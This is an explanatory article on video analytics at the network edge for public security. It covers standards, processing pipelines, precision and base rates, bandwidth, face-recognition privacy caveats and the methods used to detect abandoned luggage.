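# Video analytics at the network edge for public security

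## What edge video analytics does and where the idea came from

Edge video analytics is the automatic analysis of security-camera footage on computers in or near the cameras, rather than in a distant data centre. The computer may be the camera itself, a box at the site or a server at the network operator's local node. In public security, the software mostly reports events that an operator has defined beforehand by type of object, zone, duration and time of day, such as a bag left alone for too long or a person in a closed area. When such an event occurs, the equipment raises an alert and sends a central server a short description of what the video shows instead of the video itself. The same equipment can also compare faces, for instance to open a door for staff.

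Many systems that do these jobs run on an operator's own central servers rather than at the edge. The tasks and software are largely the same either way, so it is worth checking where a given system does its computing.

### From the camera to the operator

Suppose a traveller sets a suitcase down in a station hall and walks off. A detection program finds the objects in each camera image, draws a box around each one and labels it with a class such as person, bag or trolley. A tracking program links the boxes from one image to the next and gives each object a temporary number. The record of an object's positions over time is called its track. After half a minute, the traveller's track leads towards the exit, while the suitcase's track stays in one place.

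The camera industry's standard, ONVIF's *Analytics Service Specification* (2026), divides the system into two parts at this point. (ONVIF is an industry body that defines common interfaces for networked security products.) An "analytics engine" does everything up to the tracks and outputs a description of the scene. According to the camera maker Axis, the description of a single video frame holds the state of every tracked object in it. A "rule engine" then compares this description with the operator's rules, which can cover a virtual line that nobody may cross, a polygon around a protected area, or an abandoned object. The rule engine works on a list of objects and positions, without going back to the pixels.

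For the suitcase, the rule might be to flag any bag left unattended in the main hall for two minutes. When the scene meets those conditions, the rule engine issues an event. A message then goes out over the network with the object's type, position, time and track number. These are metadata, or data that describe what the video shows. The receiver is usually video management software in a control room. ONVIF's *Profile M*, the set of interfaces for this step, allows the sender to be a camera or a program on a server or in the cloud. The wider specification lets an installer put any of the engines on any device in the network, so "edge" describes where the installer chose to put them.

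The alert then goes to an operator, who looks at the scene. The operator might see the owner at a ticket machine two metres away and dismiss the alert, or see nobody and send staff to the hall. The software has detected only that a bag-shaped object has not moved and that nobody seems to be with it, so the operator has to judge whether the bag is dangerous or just forgotten. The operator needs a picture to do this, which descriptions of the design tend to omit. A system that normally sends only metadata must therefore release a still image or a clip with every alert, including false ones.

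### The proposal to put servers at base stations

The idea of computing near the user is older than its use with cameras. *The Emergence of Edge Computing* (Satyanarayanan, 2017) traces it to the late 1990s, when the company Akamai began storing copies of web pages on machines close to readers. In 2009, Satyanarayanan and three co-authors proposed cloudlets, which are small, dispersed data centres that run arbitrary programs for nearby mobile devices. Telephone companies had suitable places for such machines at their base stations, where they already had equipment. Nokia and IBM introduced a computing platform for 4G networks in early 2013.

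In September 2014, staff of six companies (Huawei, IBM, Intel, Nokia Networks, NTT DOCOMO and Vodafone) published the white paper *Mobile-Edge Computing* (Patel, Hu and colleagues, 2014). It called for a common standard and proposed placing ordinary servers at the edge of the mobile network and opening them to other firms' applications. The motive was partly commercial, because network operators could charge application providers for the storage, bandwidth and processing they used. Video analytics is one of six uses the paper describes. Cameras send their video over the 4G uplink to the edge server, where one application converts and stores the streams. Another analyses them and reports configurable events, such as "object movement, lost child, abandoned luggage". It then sends low-bandwidth metadata to a central server, where staff can search it in a database.

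This 2014 paragraph already includes both the lost child and the low-bandwidth metadata, which recur in later accounts of the technology. It does not mention face recognition. The paragraph shows where the idea came from, but it gives no evidence that the technology works. Patel and colleagues present their examples as already demonstrated and quantify the benefit of caching web content, but for video analytics they name no site, test or error rate.

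The European Telecommunications Standards Institute (ETSI), which also developed mobile standards such as GSM, took up the proposal. On 30 October 2014, it announced the new group's first meeting (ETSI, 2014). The group's framework is now called multi-access edge computing (MEC) and covers fixed as well as mobile networks. The first version of the group's requirements, *Mobile Edge Computing (MEC); Technical Requirements* (ETSI, 2016), included a use case headed "Security, safety, data analytics". The use case remains in version 3.2.1, *Multi-access Edge Computing (MEC); Use Cases and Requirements* (ETSI, 2024), as clause A.4.

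That clause describes an application on a server close to the radio network. The application receives a very large amount of data from cameras and other sensors, extracts the useful metadata and sends it to a central server. It may keep a subset of the data locally "for a certain period for later cross-check verification". The clause keeps the 2014 example of abandoned luggage, drops the lost child and adds "authorized access (e.g. with face recognition)", alongside the monitoring of car parks. It also suggests supplementing the information with device location tracking, which in the 2014 white paper means locating active phones and other terminals from the network's own measurements. A station that ran its cameras through a mobile operator's edge server could in principle combine the video data with device locations.

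Clause A.4 is in an informative annex, which uses examples to derive requirements for storage, connectivity, and starting and stopping applications on the server platform. The clause is not a specification for a security system. ETSI sets no level of accuracy there and does not mention a person who checks the alerts. The first specifications from the fourth phase of the group's work also concern the platform and its interfaces (ETSI, 2025).

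### Three claims for the design

Supporters of the edge design argue mainly that it reduces network traffic, speeds up response and exposes images less. These claims are plausible, but they were made before the systems were built, mostly by people who wanted them built, and they need testing against real installations.

The simplest argument for edge analytics is that it reduces network traffic. ETSI's *Mobile-Edge Computing (MEC); Service Scenarios* (2015) describes cameras that read licence plates at the entrance to a car park or a city district. The monitoring service needs only a few characters per vehicle, so sending all the video to a remote server wastes capacity. Satyanarayanan makes the same case for video from phones and puts the saving at three to six orders of magnitude. ETSI adds that analysing the video at the base station, rather than in the camera, keeps the cameras cheap,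 which matters when a city needs a great many of them. However, the video must then still cross the radio link, so the saving begins only after the base station.

In IEEE Computer Society's *Real-Time Video Analytics* (2017), Microsoft researchers argue that only a mixture of public clouds, private clusters and edge devices can analyse video from very many cameras quickly enough. Shi, Cao and colleagues (2016), in *Edge Computing*, cite an experiment in which moving a face recognition program from the cloud to the edge cut its response time from 900 to 169 milliseconds. The value of that gain depends on the task. Someone waiting at a locked door may notice a difference of 0.7 seconds. The gain is negligible for a suitcase that must stand alone for two minutes before the rule applies, and an operator will take much longer than 0.7 seconds to look at the screen. Patel and colleagues give a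 better reason to use the edge for suitcases, which is that a local server can keep running when it loses contact with the rest of the network.

Most of the public argument depends on the claim about images, which is missing from the telecom industry's early case for video analytics. Neither the 2014 video use case nor clause A.4 mentions privacy. The claim comes from academic authors. Shi and colleagues observe that owners often keep camera footage out of the cloud for privacy reasons, and propose searching it where it is stored. Satyanarayanan describes a nearby server that blurs faces or deletes sensitive passages before anything leaves the site, but the server must be within the "trust domain" of the sensor's owner. A machine that belongs to a telephone company and runs a third firm's software does not obviously meet that condition. Clause A.4 also allows large amounts of local data to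 outlive the application that collected them, so keeping data local does not guarantee that it will be deleted.

### Why most alerts can be false

An operator's daily experience of such a system depends on its precision, the share of alerts that are correct, and its recall, the share of real events that produce an alert. A system can do well on one and badly on the other.

In an invented example, 10,020 bags come to rest in front of a station's cameras in one week. Travellers have abandoned 20 of them, and the other 10,000 have an owner close by. The software raises alerts for 18 of the abandoned bags and, wrongly, for 1% of the others.

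| | Alert | No alert | Total |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Abandoned bag | 18 | 2 | 20 |
| Attended bag | 100 | 9,900 | 10,000 |
| Total | 118 | 9,902 | 10,020 |

Recall is 18 out of 20, or 90%. Precision is 18 out of 118, or about 15%, so more than five alerts in six are false, even though the software wrongly flags only one attended bag in a hundred.

The cause is the base rate, the share of all bags that people really abandon, which in this example is about 0.2%. If *r* is the recall, *f* the rate of false alerts among attended bags and *b* the base rate, then

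$$\text{precision} = \frac{r\,b}{r\,b + f\,(1-b)}$$

When *b* is very small, the second term in the denominator dominates, so even a low *f* produces more false alerts than true ones. For half the alerts in the example to be right, *f* would have to fall from 1% to 0.18%.

The base rate depends on the place, not the software. With 200 abandoned bags among the same 10,000 attended ones, the software would reach a precision of 64%; with two, it would stay under 2%. Demonstrations in which actors leave a bag every few minutes therefore call for caution. They can give a fair estimate of recall, but the precision measured in them is almost useless for predicting precision in ordinary use.

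Accuracy, the share of all decisions that are correct, is an even worse guide. The software in the table classifies 99% of the bags correctly, but a device that never raised an alert would be correct for 99.8% of them.

False alerts take up operators' time. At half a minute each, the 118 alerts take an operator about an hour a week, which one station could easily manage. A control room that served a hundred such halls would need about 98 hours a week, more than two full-time posts, and would spend most of that time on bags whose owners were standing next to them. Operators can reduce the number of alerts by requiring a higher score or a longer wait before the rule applies, but then some real events will produce a late alert or none. Operators may not notice these failures, because the control room's alert log is enough to calculate precision but not recall. To measure recall, someone has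 to search the footage for events the software missed, or stage events.

### Detecting an event, recognising a person again, naming a person

Reporting the suitcase is an example of event detection. The software has to detect that a bag has stayed in one place for a certain time with nobody nearby. It does not have to identify the owner. The traveller's track carries a temporary number that has no meaning outside that camera's view.

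The staff who find the suitcase will probably want to know who left it and where that person went. This requires re-identification, which means recognising the same person in another camera or at another time by appearance, without needing a name. The software converts the traveller's image into an embedding, a list of numbers designed so that pictures of the same person produce similar lists, and searches the other cameras' output for close matches. The search might show that the person in the green coat took the stairs to platform 4. Staff would then have a record of that person's movements through the station, even if nobody has a name yet.

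Naming the traveller requires an outside source of identities. In identification (1:N), software compares the face with a gallery, a set of templates from enrolled people, and returns the best match if it is good enough. In verification (1:1), the person claims an identity, for example by presenting a staff card, and the software compares the face with the template for that identity alone. A door can use either method, and both make errors of their own.

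ETSI's clause A.4 lists abandoned luggage and face recognition together as instances of "monitoring of an area for specific events". That grouping is reasonable for a server platform, since both are programs that take in video and output metadata, but they affect the people being filmed very differently. A luggage rule needs to find people only to check whether one of them is near the bag, while a face search in a public hall has to compute a template from every face it examines, including those of people who are not in any gallery. ONVIF's specification separates the two more, placing the rule for abandoned objects among the general rules and face recognition in a separate annex on recognition.

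The lost child example from 2014 fits poorly in the list of configurable events. A lost child looks much like any other child, so an operator cannot define one by object type, zone and duration, as they can an abandoned bag. Shi and colleagues, who use the same example, describe sending a request to find a particular child to the cameras and phones in an area, each of which searches its own footage. This is a search for an individual, by appearance or by face, although lost children and abandoned bags are usually mentioned together.

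## Dividing the work between camera, edge server and central server

Before software can apply a rule to an object, such as a suitcase in a station hall, it has to turn compressed video into a list of objects and their positions. It does this in a fixed sequence of steps, and an installer can stop after almost any step and run the rest on another machine. Where the installer splits the sequence determines how much computing equipment the site needs, how much data crosses the network and who could see the pictures.

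Xu, Razavi and Zheng (2023), in *Edge Video Analytics*, sort the available machines by size and ownership. A smart camera can respond fastest, but its chip cannot run heavy models. A server on the premises has more power, but every site then needs its own set-up and maintenance staff. An edge cloud belongs to a provider, which spares the station that work, but the data has to travel further over the network. Hu, Luo and colleagues (2023), in *Edge-Based Video Analytics*, distinguish between giving each camera its own edge computer, which is simple and reliable, and having many cameras share one. This choice affects the budget. Separate computers become a burden as the number of cameras grows, so many designs use shared machines, which have to divide their time among the cameras.

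### The steps and what they cost

| Step | Takes in | Passes on | Computing cost | Where it can run |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Decoding | Compressed video | Full images | Moderate | Site box, edge server, cloud |
| Frame sampling | 25 to 30 images a second | Perhaps 5 to 10 | Almost none | Anywhere |
| Motion filter | Sampled images | Images with changes | Low | Camera or anything larger |
| Object detection | Images | Boxes, classes, scores | High | Camera (small models), site box, edge server, cloud |
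| Tracking | Boxes | Tracks | Low to moderate | Usually beside the detector |
| Event rule | Tracks | Events | Very low | Anywhere |
| Message | Events or tracks | Short records | Very low | Beside the rule or tracker |

Decoding is the only step that makes the data much bigger. A high-definition stream of 4 Mbit/s becomes about 1.2 Gbit/s of raw pixels (1,920 × 1,080 pixels of three bytes each, 25 times a second). Software on the camera's own chip can avoid decoding by reading the images before they are compressed. *Scaling Real-Time Traffic Analytics on Edge-Cloud Fabrics for City-Scale Camera Networks* (2026) shows that forwarding video without decoding it takes little processing power. In its test network, Raspberry Pi computers stood in for the cameras and forwarded their streams this way, and the median processor load stayed below 25%.

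Frame sampling discards most images, which leaves more time to process the rest. At 30 frames a second, the later steps have 33 milliseconds for each frame if they handle frames one at a time; at five frames a second, they have 200. A motionless suitcase is just as easy to detect at the lower rate, but a person running at five metres a second moves a metre between samples, and in a crowd the tracker may link the wrong people. Sampling also reduces decoding by less than it reduces the number of frames analysed. Compressed video stores most frames as changes to other frames, so the decoder often has to rebuild images that the next step discards.

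A motion filter compares each image with an earlier one, or with a picture of the empty scene, and passes on only the images that have changed. It can run on an ordinary processor without a graphics chip. Its output can be as small as one bit per cell of a grid laid over the image, for motion or no motion, as in one ONVIF format. In an empty hall at night, the filter can eliminate nearly all of the detector's work. But it can miss abandoned luggage, because a suitcase stops moving when it is left behind. The later steps therefore have to keep a record of the bag until there is evidence that it has gone.

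Object detection takes most of the computing. Live systems often use one-stage detectors, neural networks such as the YOLO family that find and label objects in a single pass. Xu and colleagues describe these detectors as much faster but less accurate than those that first propose regions and then classify them. One-stage detectors still need a lot of computing power. *ASTRA* (Ghasemi, Kostic and colleagues, 2026) reports that a conventional detector working on one 1K-resolution stream at 30 frames a second can use most of an edge graphics processor (GPU).

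Tracking takes far less computation. The vehicle tracker in *Edge Assisted Multi-Camera Vehicle Tracking Framework for Real-Time and Scalable Deployment* (2025) took 3 to 6 milliseconds a frame on a Jetson AGX Orin, a small Nvidia computer for running neural networks on site. A slower offline tracker kept the vehicles' identities more consistently. If a tracker also computes an embedding for every box, the computation grows with the number of boxes.

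The event rule compares a few coordinates with a polygon and a clock, so it needs very little computation. *Towards Practical Precision Agriculture* (2026) gives timings for the same whole chain on a cheaper board, the Jetson Orin Nano Super, using videos of fruit rather than travellers. Frames took 121 to 156 milliseconds from the decoder to the tracker and 122 to 158 milliseconds to the end of the analysis, so the last step added a millisecond or two. The board drew 8 to 10 watts. It kept up with 30 frames a second, or one every 33 milliseconds, because the steps worked on different frames at the same time.

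### Where the delay comes from

The time taken to process a single frame is a poor guide to how long an alert takes. *From Skeletons to Semantics* (2026) describes a public-safety system that runs on a Jetson Thor board and recognises actions from the positions of people's limbs. Its end-to-end delay was 2.54 seconds, of which 2.39 seconds were spent collecting enough video to judge a movement. Everything else took about 0.15 seconds, so a faster chip would hardly shorten the delay.

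Shared machines at real sites can be much slower. *YUTELA* (2026) reports on a system that monitors 31 cameras at four sites for unusual events, again using Jetson Thor boards. On a campus with eight cameras, the slowest processing rate for any camera was 11 frames a second and the longest delay was 16.7 seconds. At another site the figures were 3 frames a second and 37.4 seconds. The load depended on the number of cameras, their frame rates and the number of people in view. These are worst cases, but an operator has to plan for them. A delay of 37 seconds is tolerable for a bag that must stand alone for two minutes before it counts as abandoned, but too long when a person has climbed down onto a railway track.

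The second layer of the public-safety system on the Jetson Thor is a vision-language model, which takes images and a written question and answers in text. It can describe situations that nobody defined beforehand. The model, used in compressed form, has 35 billion parameters, and its delay was 5.49 seconds. Much smaller models now run on much smaller boards. *Seeing at the Edge* (2026) describes an August 2026 test of Qwen2-VL-2B, a model of about two billion parameters, on a Raspberry Pi 5 and a Jetson Orin Nano. Mean power was 6 to 9 watts, about the same as for the fruit-counting chain. A model that draws little power can still be slow to answer, and the energy used for each answer is the power multiplied by the time the model takes.

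For now, these models probably make most sense as a second check on pictures that the detector and the rule have already picked out. At 5.5 seconds per alert, the larger model would need about 11 minutes a week to check the 118 alerts in the earlier station example. The timings don't show whether it would dismiss the hundred false alerts and keep the 18 true ones.

### Choosing settings for many cameras

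An operator whose computers cannot keep up with its cameras can shrink the images, process fewer of them or use a smaller model. The YOLOv8 detector, for example, comes in versions with about 11, 26 and 68 million parameters. *Multi-Pedestrian Safety Warning at Urban Intersections Use Case of Digital Twin* (2026) notes that the larger versions detect better but are slower and need more memory. Shrinking the images causes the most trouble with small or distant objects. A suitcase that spans 40 pixels in an image 3,840 pixels wide spans fewer than nine after the image is shrunk to a width of 832, which leaves little detail for a detector to use. Processing fewer images causes the most trouble with fast objects. The right compromise therefore depends on the scene, which changes during the day.

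A scheduler is a program that divides the work for all the cameras. The simplest approach is to measure capacity in advance. The scheduler in *TrafficFab* (2026) uses a profile of each type of device. To create each profile, the developers added video streams until the device could no longer process 20 of the 25 frames arriving each second. The scheduler also takes energy into account when it distributes the cameras, since roadside boxes may have to run on batteries or solar power during a grid failure. Other schedulers divide the work more finely. Elf, described in *A Survey on Efficiency Optimization Techniques for DNN-based Video Analytics* (2025), cuts up individual frames and spreads the pieces over several machines.

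Ghasemi and colleagues instead let each camera's settings change every minute. Their system, ASTRA, chooses among 12 combinations of three image sizes (832, 608 or 416 pixels square) and four frame rates (30, 15, 10 or 5 a second). The most demanding combination has 24 times as many pixels per second as the least demanding. If *A(x)* is the accuracy of a setting *x* and *L(x)* its delay, the scheduler looks for the setting that solves

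$$\max_x \; c_a A(x) - c_l L(x) \quad \text{subject to} \quad A(x) \ge \alpha,\; L(x) \le \beta$$

The weights *c* express how much the operator cares about accuracy and delay, and α and β are the limits. In most tests, the researchers set the accuracy weight to zero and α to 0.85, so the system looked for the fastest setting that was accurate enough.

Neither function is known in advance, so ASTRA has to test settings. At the start of each minute, it spends four to seven seconds running the detector on 0.2-second pieces of video. After each trial, it updates an optimistic and a pessimistic estimate for every setting, then tries the one with the best optimistic estimate. It stops when the pessimistic estimate for the leading setting is at least as good as the optimistic estimate for its closest rival.

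Live video has no hand-made labels to score a trial against, so ASTRA uses the detector's own output on the highest-quality video as the reference. It requests about one second of this video, at roughly 10 Mbit/s, and makes the smaller versions from it on the server. Switching the cameras' quality instead would take between 0.4 and more than 1.2 seconds each time, about twenty times as long. ASTRA measures agreement with the reference using the F1 score, 2*PR*/(*P* + *R*), where *P* is precision and *R* is recall.

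The researchers ran ASTRA on two live cameras above a Manhattan junction, for half an hour at 4 pm and half an hour at 4 am. It kept accuracy above or close to 0.85 and chose lighter settings when traffic was thin. They then streamed recordings from the same cameras as if they came from two, four or eight cameras. ASTRA met the target more than 90% of the time and stayed within 10% of the best result possible with full hindsight, using about 2% of a GPU per camera. A search adapted from Chameleon, a 2018 system, missed the target more than 30% of the time. A version that relied on the detector's confidence scores missed it 75% to 90% of the time.

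That is a good result for the scheduler, but the 0.85 measures agreement with the same detector at full quality, not with what was in the street. If the detector misses a pedestrian at full quality, a less demanding setting can miss the same pedestrian without lowering its score. The score also covers all the vehicles and pedestrians in view, and a setting that detects those well may still miss a small bag at the far end of a hall.

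### The 5G testbed in Jammu

Tests on mobile networks have mainly measured speed. In a 2022 case study, Intel described a Madrid laboratory trial with Ericsson, Telefónica and Capgemini Engineering, in which cameras with SIM cards sent video to an edge server running software to detect intruders and helmets. The software's maker measured a delay under 30 milliseconds, but the case study does not specify which steps that figure covers and gives no error rate. *A 5G-Edge Architecture for Computational Offloading of Computer Vision Applications* (2025) compares an edge server with the cloud and attributes most of the difference to data transfer time rather than processing time.

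In *MEC-based Smart Surveillance in 5G/6G Networks* (2025), Singh, Bera and Bansal reported errors as well as delays. At the Indian Institute of Technology Jammu, they connected a camera over 5G to an edge server, where two programs analysed the same video. The first finds faces, turns each into an embedding of 512 numbers and compares it with the embeddings of enrolled people. It labels a face unknown if no match is close enough, and it counts an unknown person inside a marked zone as an intruder. The second tracks key points on the body and reports loitering when someone stays in an area for more than five seconds. That threshold suits a demonstration, but in a station hall it would also flag people who stop to read the timetable.

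Processing took 218 milliseconds a frame on average, of which detection accounted for about 155. The network added only 3 to 4 milliseconds at full resolution. The alert took 4.2 seconds on average to reach the user's phone, because the system sent it through the messaging service Telegram, whose servers needed 2.5 to 4.5 seconds. The edge server therefore accounted for about 6% of the total delay. Moving the analysis to a distant data centre might have added a tenth of a second or so, too little for the user to notice given the wait for Telegram. The system also crops the face before calling Telegram, so it may well have sent face pictures through another company's servers even though it analyses the video locally.

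The paper reports recognition errors over 300 frames with one person in view and 300 with several:

| | One person | Several people |
|---|---:|---:|
| Precision | 80% | 78% |
| Recall | 88% | 55% |

With several people in view, the software missed nearly half the enrolled faces, mostly because people turned away or stood in front of one another, and it often labelled the people it missed as intruders. In the single-person test, 73 of the 357 positive results were wrong, about one in five, though Singh and colleagues call false positives rare. Frames from one video resemble each other, so 300 frames provide much less evidence than 300 separate tests would. The paper gives no error rate for loitering.

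Its reported speeds are also not quite consistent. One table shows 4.6 frames a second, while server monitoring shows 10 to 13. Halving the image size unexpectedly made processing slower. These figures support an estimate of a few hundred milliseconds, but nothing more exact.

### What a message contains

ONVIF's specification of June 2026 defines how a camera or server describes a scene. The usual format is XML, a text format that marks each item with a named tag. In this invented record, the tracker reports a bag that has just stopped moving:

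```xml
<tt:Frame UtcTime="2026-11-17T08:42:10.200" Source="HallTracker">
  <tt:Object ObjectId="47">
    <tt:Appearance>
      <tt:Shape>
        <tt:BoundingBox left="0.10" top="-0.35" right="0.18" bottom="-0.52"/>
        <tt:CenterOfGravity x="0.14" y="-0.44"/>
      </tt:Shape>
      <tt:Class>
        <tt:Type Likelihood="0.83">Bag</tt:Type>
      </tt:Class>
    </tt:Appearance>
    <tt:Behaviour>
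      <tt:Idle/>
    </tt:Behaviour>
  </tt:Object>
</tt:Frame>
```

`UtcTime` ties the record to an exact video frame so that someone can find it later. `Source` names the program that produced the record. `ObjectId` is the track's temporary number. If the tracker first notices the bag when its owner walks away, a separate entry can link the two by recording that object 47 (the bag) split off from, say, object 31 (the owner).

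`BoundingBox` gives the edges of the box around the bag, and `CenterOfGravity` gives its middle. Both use coordinates from −1 to 1, with zero at the centre of the image, whatever the resolution. This prevents a mistake that Singh and colleagues made in Jammu, where they drew their zones on a shrunken snapshot and the coordinates did not fit the full-size video. `Type` holds the class and the software's confidence in it. Manufacturers can add their own class names, so one camera may report a "Bag" and another "Luggage".

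`Idle` means that the object has stopped. The camera then leaves the bag out of its records until something about it changes, and the receiver has to treat the bag as still there. A device may also skip frames in which it detects nothing. A lack of data could then also mean that the device has broken down, as edge devices did in a London trial, so ONVIF recommends sending a description regularly even when it is empty.

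When the rule for abandoned objects applies, a second, shorter message follows. Its topic gives the kind of rule, its source identifies the camera and the particular rule, and its data contains the object's number, 47. The message may also include the object's class and position; otherwise, the receiver has to look them up in the earlier records. The scene descriptions can be streamed alongside the video or sent through MQTT, a protocol in which devices publish messages under topics and other programs subscribe to the topics they want.

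The format can hold much more, including clothing, estimated age and other details that can reveal a lot about people. It also has fields for pictures of a single object or the whole scene, so a metadata stream can contain photographs.

### The bandwidth calculation

If 500 cameras each send video at 4 Mbit/s, the central server needs a connection of 2 Gbit/s. Suppose instead that each camera describes ten objects five times a second, with 200 bytes for each object:

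$$10 \times 200 \times 5 = 10{,}000 \text{ bytes per second} = 80 \text{ kbit/s}$$

That is a fiftieth of the data rate of the video, and the 500 cameras together need 40 Mbit/s. The result depends heavily on the assumptions. The object in the XML example takes up about 300 bytes even without spaces and line breaks. Some cameras also report far more often than five times a second. The tracker described in Axis' *Data sources*, for example, reports every tracked object in every video frame.

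| What the cameras send | Per camera | 500 cameras |
|---|---:|---:|
| Video | 4 Mbit/s | 2 Gbit/s |
| 10 objects, 200 bytes, 5 times a second | 80 kbit/s | 40 Mbit/s |
| 10 objects, 200 bytes, 30 times a second | 480 kbit/s | 240 Mbit/s |
| 50 objects, 300 bytes, 30 times a second | 3.6 Mbit/s | 1.8 Gbit/s |
| 118 events a week, 1,000 bytes each | 1.6 bit/s | 0.8 kbit/s |
| 118 events a week, each with a 10-second clip | 7.8 kbit/s | 3.9 Mbit/s |

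In a crowded hall, a careless configuration can make the description almost as large as the video. Embeddings add to it as well. A face embedding like the one in Jammu takes about 2,000 bytes at four bytes per number, ten times the allowance for a whole object. Messages about events alone need almost nothing, and even with a clip attached to every alert they use about a five-hundredth of the video's bandwidth. (The clips are averaged over the week here. Each one still needs several seconds at 4 Mbit/s when it is sent.)

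*AI-Native 6G for Distributed Intelligence* (2026) gives a similar saving for 1,000 cameras. On-site equipment analyses the raw video and sends on mainly metadata, with selected frames where necessary. This cuts traffic by 98.8%, a factor of about 83, compared with a centralised system.

The benefit of sending less video depends on the network. A building with fibre can carry 2 Gbit/s without much trouble, but mobile networks have less spare capacity. The Madrid trial measured 400 Mbit/s between the cameras and the edge server, which is enough for 100 such cameras but not for 500, and 4G bandwidth caused problems in a French trial. To reduce the load on the radio link, video must be analysed in the camera or in a box at the site, because video sent to an edge server at the base station still crosses that link.

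### What is lost when the video stays behind

Operators need a picture to check each alert, and investigators who arrive a week later need the footage, because the metadata holds only what the software extracted at the time. If the detector classified a suitcase as a chair, a search for bags will not find it. Investigators also cannot use the metadata to learn something the software did not record, such as whether the suitcase's owner spoke to somebody before leaving.

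Improving the software also requires images. A detector that keeps mistaking trolleys for luggage in one hall needs labelled pictures of those trolleys. In *YUTELA*'s design, a central server does the periodic training, which leaves the edge processors free for live video, but this training depends on footage from the sites. Without footage, operators also cannot search for events the detector missed, so its recall in ordinary use stays unknown.

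The usual approach is to store video at the site where it is recorded and fetch clips when someone needs them. One camera at 4 Mbit/s fills about 43 gigabytes a day, or 1.3 terabytes in 30 days, so a site with many cameras needs a lot of storage and someone to protect it from theft and failure. *The AnyLog Edge Data Fabric* (2026) describes a system that keeps video and snapshots in local storage, and metadata in a local database with pointers to the matching recordings. A user elsewhere can search the metadata across all the sites and play back the matching clip. Commercial software offers similar searches. Milestone's *Metadata Search integration* (2025) explains to other firms how to format their metadata so that the search function in Milestone's video management software can find it.

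This restores much of what the operator had lost. It also weakens the claim that only metadata leaves the site. A central user with the right permissions can search weeks of recordings from hundreds of sites and retrieve any scene, and so can an intruder with that user's password. The metadata makes the search faster than in an ordinary video archive.

In some products, the separation between metadata and video is only a setting. A program can receive metadata without pictures from an Axis camera by requesting a stream address that includes `video=0`, as given in Axis' *RTSP*. The requesting program makes that choice, so the site has to enforce any ban on video through access rights. Most such systems do not send video continuously, but how much they send on request depends on who may ask, how long the site keeps recordings and whether anybody checks the log of requests.

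## How software decides that an object has been abandoned

An event rule can only compare measurements, so someone has to define "abandoned" in terms of an object, an owner, a distance and a time. A widely used definition comes from the Performance Evaluation of Tracking and Surveillance (PETS) research workshops, whose 2006 benchmark uses scenes staged at a British railway station. *Detecting Abandoned Luggage Items in a Public Space* (Smith, Quelhas and Gatica-Perez, 2006) sets out the rules. The owner is the person who enters the scene with the item. The item is attended while the owner touches it or stands within two metres of it, measured on the floor. Beyond two metres it is unattended, and beyond three it is abandoned. The software should give a warning once the item has been unattended for 30 seconds and an alarm once it has been abandoned for 30 seconds.

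PETS 2007 kept the three-metre distance but cut the time to 15 seconds. The Home Office's *Imagery Library for Intelligent Detection Systems* (2011), a British government test library for video analytics, uses a marked detection area instead of a distance. An object counts as abandoned when its owner has left the area without it and has not returned after 60 seconds.

The choice matters a good deal, as four invented travellers show. Each sets down a suitcase and walks away from it.

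| What the owner does | 2 m, 30 s (PETS warning) | 3 m, 30 s (PETS alarm) | 3 m, 60 s | Out of the area, 60 s (Home Office) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Uses a ticket machine 2.5 m away for 45 s | Alert | None | None | None |
| Goes to a kiosk 10 m away, back within 50 s | Alert | Alert | None | None |
| Sits on a bench 15 m away, in view, for 10 minutes | Alert | Alert | Alert | None |
| Leaves the hall for good | Alert | Alert | Alert | Alert |

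A longer time threshold removes the alerts for short errands but equally delays the alert when a traveller has really left. The Home Office rule produces the fewest alerts here, but it would miss someone who leaves a dangerous bag and watches it from the bench. It also fails at the edge of the picture, where an owner standing a metre from the suitcase but outside the camera's view counts as gone. The Comité d'évaluation's *Expérimentation de traitements algorithmiques d'images légalement collectées* (2025), the official assessment of the French trials around the 2024 Olympics, discusses this case and concludes that it is fair to say the detection worked, because an operator can then check the scene.

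The distance is harder to measure than the time. Two metres cover more pixels near the camera than at the far end of the hall, so the installer has to calibrate each camera to convert image positions into floor positions. The software usually takes the bottom of the box around a person as the position of the feet. If luggage hides the legs, that point is too high in the image, and the software places the person too far from the camera. The PETS warning and alarm distances differ by only one metre, so a modest error can change the result.

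The word "object" also needs a definition. The Home Office's test footage includes abandoned bottles, drinks cans and newspapers as well as suitcases. SNCF, the French state railway, considered opaque bags and gas cylinders worth checking, but not things with visible contents or none, such as brooms and cleaning buckets. An alert for a bucket can therefore be correct under the software's rule for abandonment and still waste the operator's time.

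### Finding what has recently stopped

The classical method needs no program that can recognise a bag. It keeps a picture of the scene without its moving contents, the background, and updates every pixel with each new image:

$$B(t) = (1-a)\,B(t-1) + a\,I(t)$$

*I(t)* is the pixel's brightness in the new image, *B(t)* is the stored brightness, and *a* is the learning rate, a number between 0 and 1. Subtracting the background from the current image leaves whatever is new. People who cross the hall cover each pixel for only a few frames and hardly alter the background. A suitcase that stays put gradually becomes part of it. After *n* frames, the suitcase makes up a share of 1 − (1 − *a*)ⁿ of the stored value, which reaches one half when

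$$n = \frac{\ln 0.5}{\ln(1-a)}$$

For *a* = 0.01, that takes 69 frames, or about 14 seconds at five frames a second. For *a* = 0.0005, it takes 1,386 frames, or about 277 seconds.

By running both backgrounds at once, the software can pick out objects that have recently stopped. The floor is in both backgrounds and a walking person is in neither, but a suitcase that arrived a minute ago is in the fast background and barely in the slow one. The difference between the two, as a share of the suitcase's full contrast with the floor, is 0.9995ⁿ − 0.99ⁿ. It peaks 63 seconds after the suitcase arrives, at 81%. If the software requires a difference of at least one half, it detects the suitcase from about 15 seconds to about 277 seconds after arrival.

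Those times hold only at five frames a second. At 30 frames a second, the same learning rates give 2.3 and 46 seconds. A scheduler such as ASTRA, which changes the frame rate to save computation, would therefore change what counts as recently stopped unless it also adjusted *a*.

The software can also mistake a removed object for an abandoned one. Suppose the suitcase stands in the hall for ten minutes before its owner collects it. The fast background soon shows bare floor, while the slow one still largely shows the suitcase. From about half a minute to nearly three minutes after the removal, the two backgrounds differ by more than one half, as they would for a new arrival. The software then needs a further test to tell removal from abandonment.

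Crowds make detection even harder. If passers-by hide the suitcase half the time, the fast background settles on a mixture of suitcase and coats, and its difference from the slow background may never reach the threshold. Practical versions reduce the problem by storing several typical values for each pixel instead of one average. But Tian, Feris and colleagues argue in *Robust Detection of Abandoned and Removed Objects in Complex Surveillance Videos* that suitable parameters for the two backgrounds are difficult to set. They credit Porikli with the two-background design, which was attractive because it did not need to track anybody.

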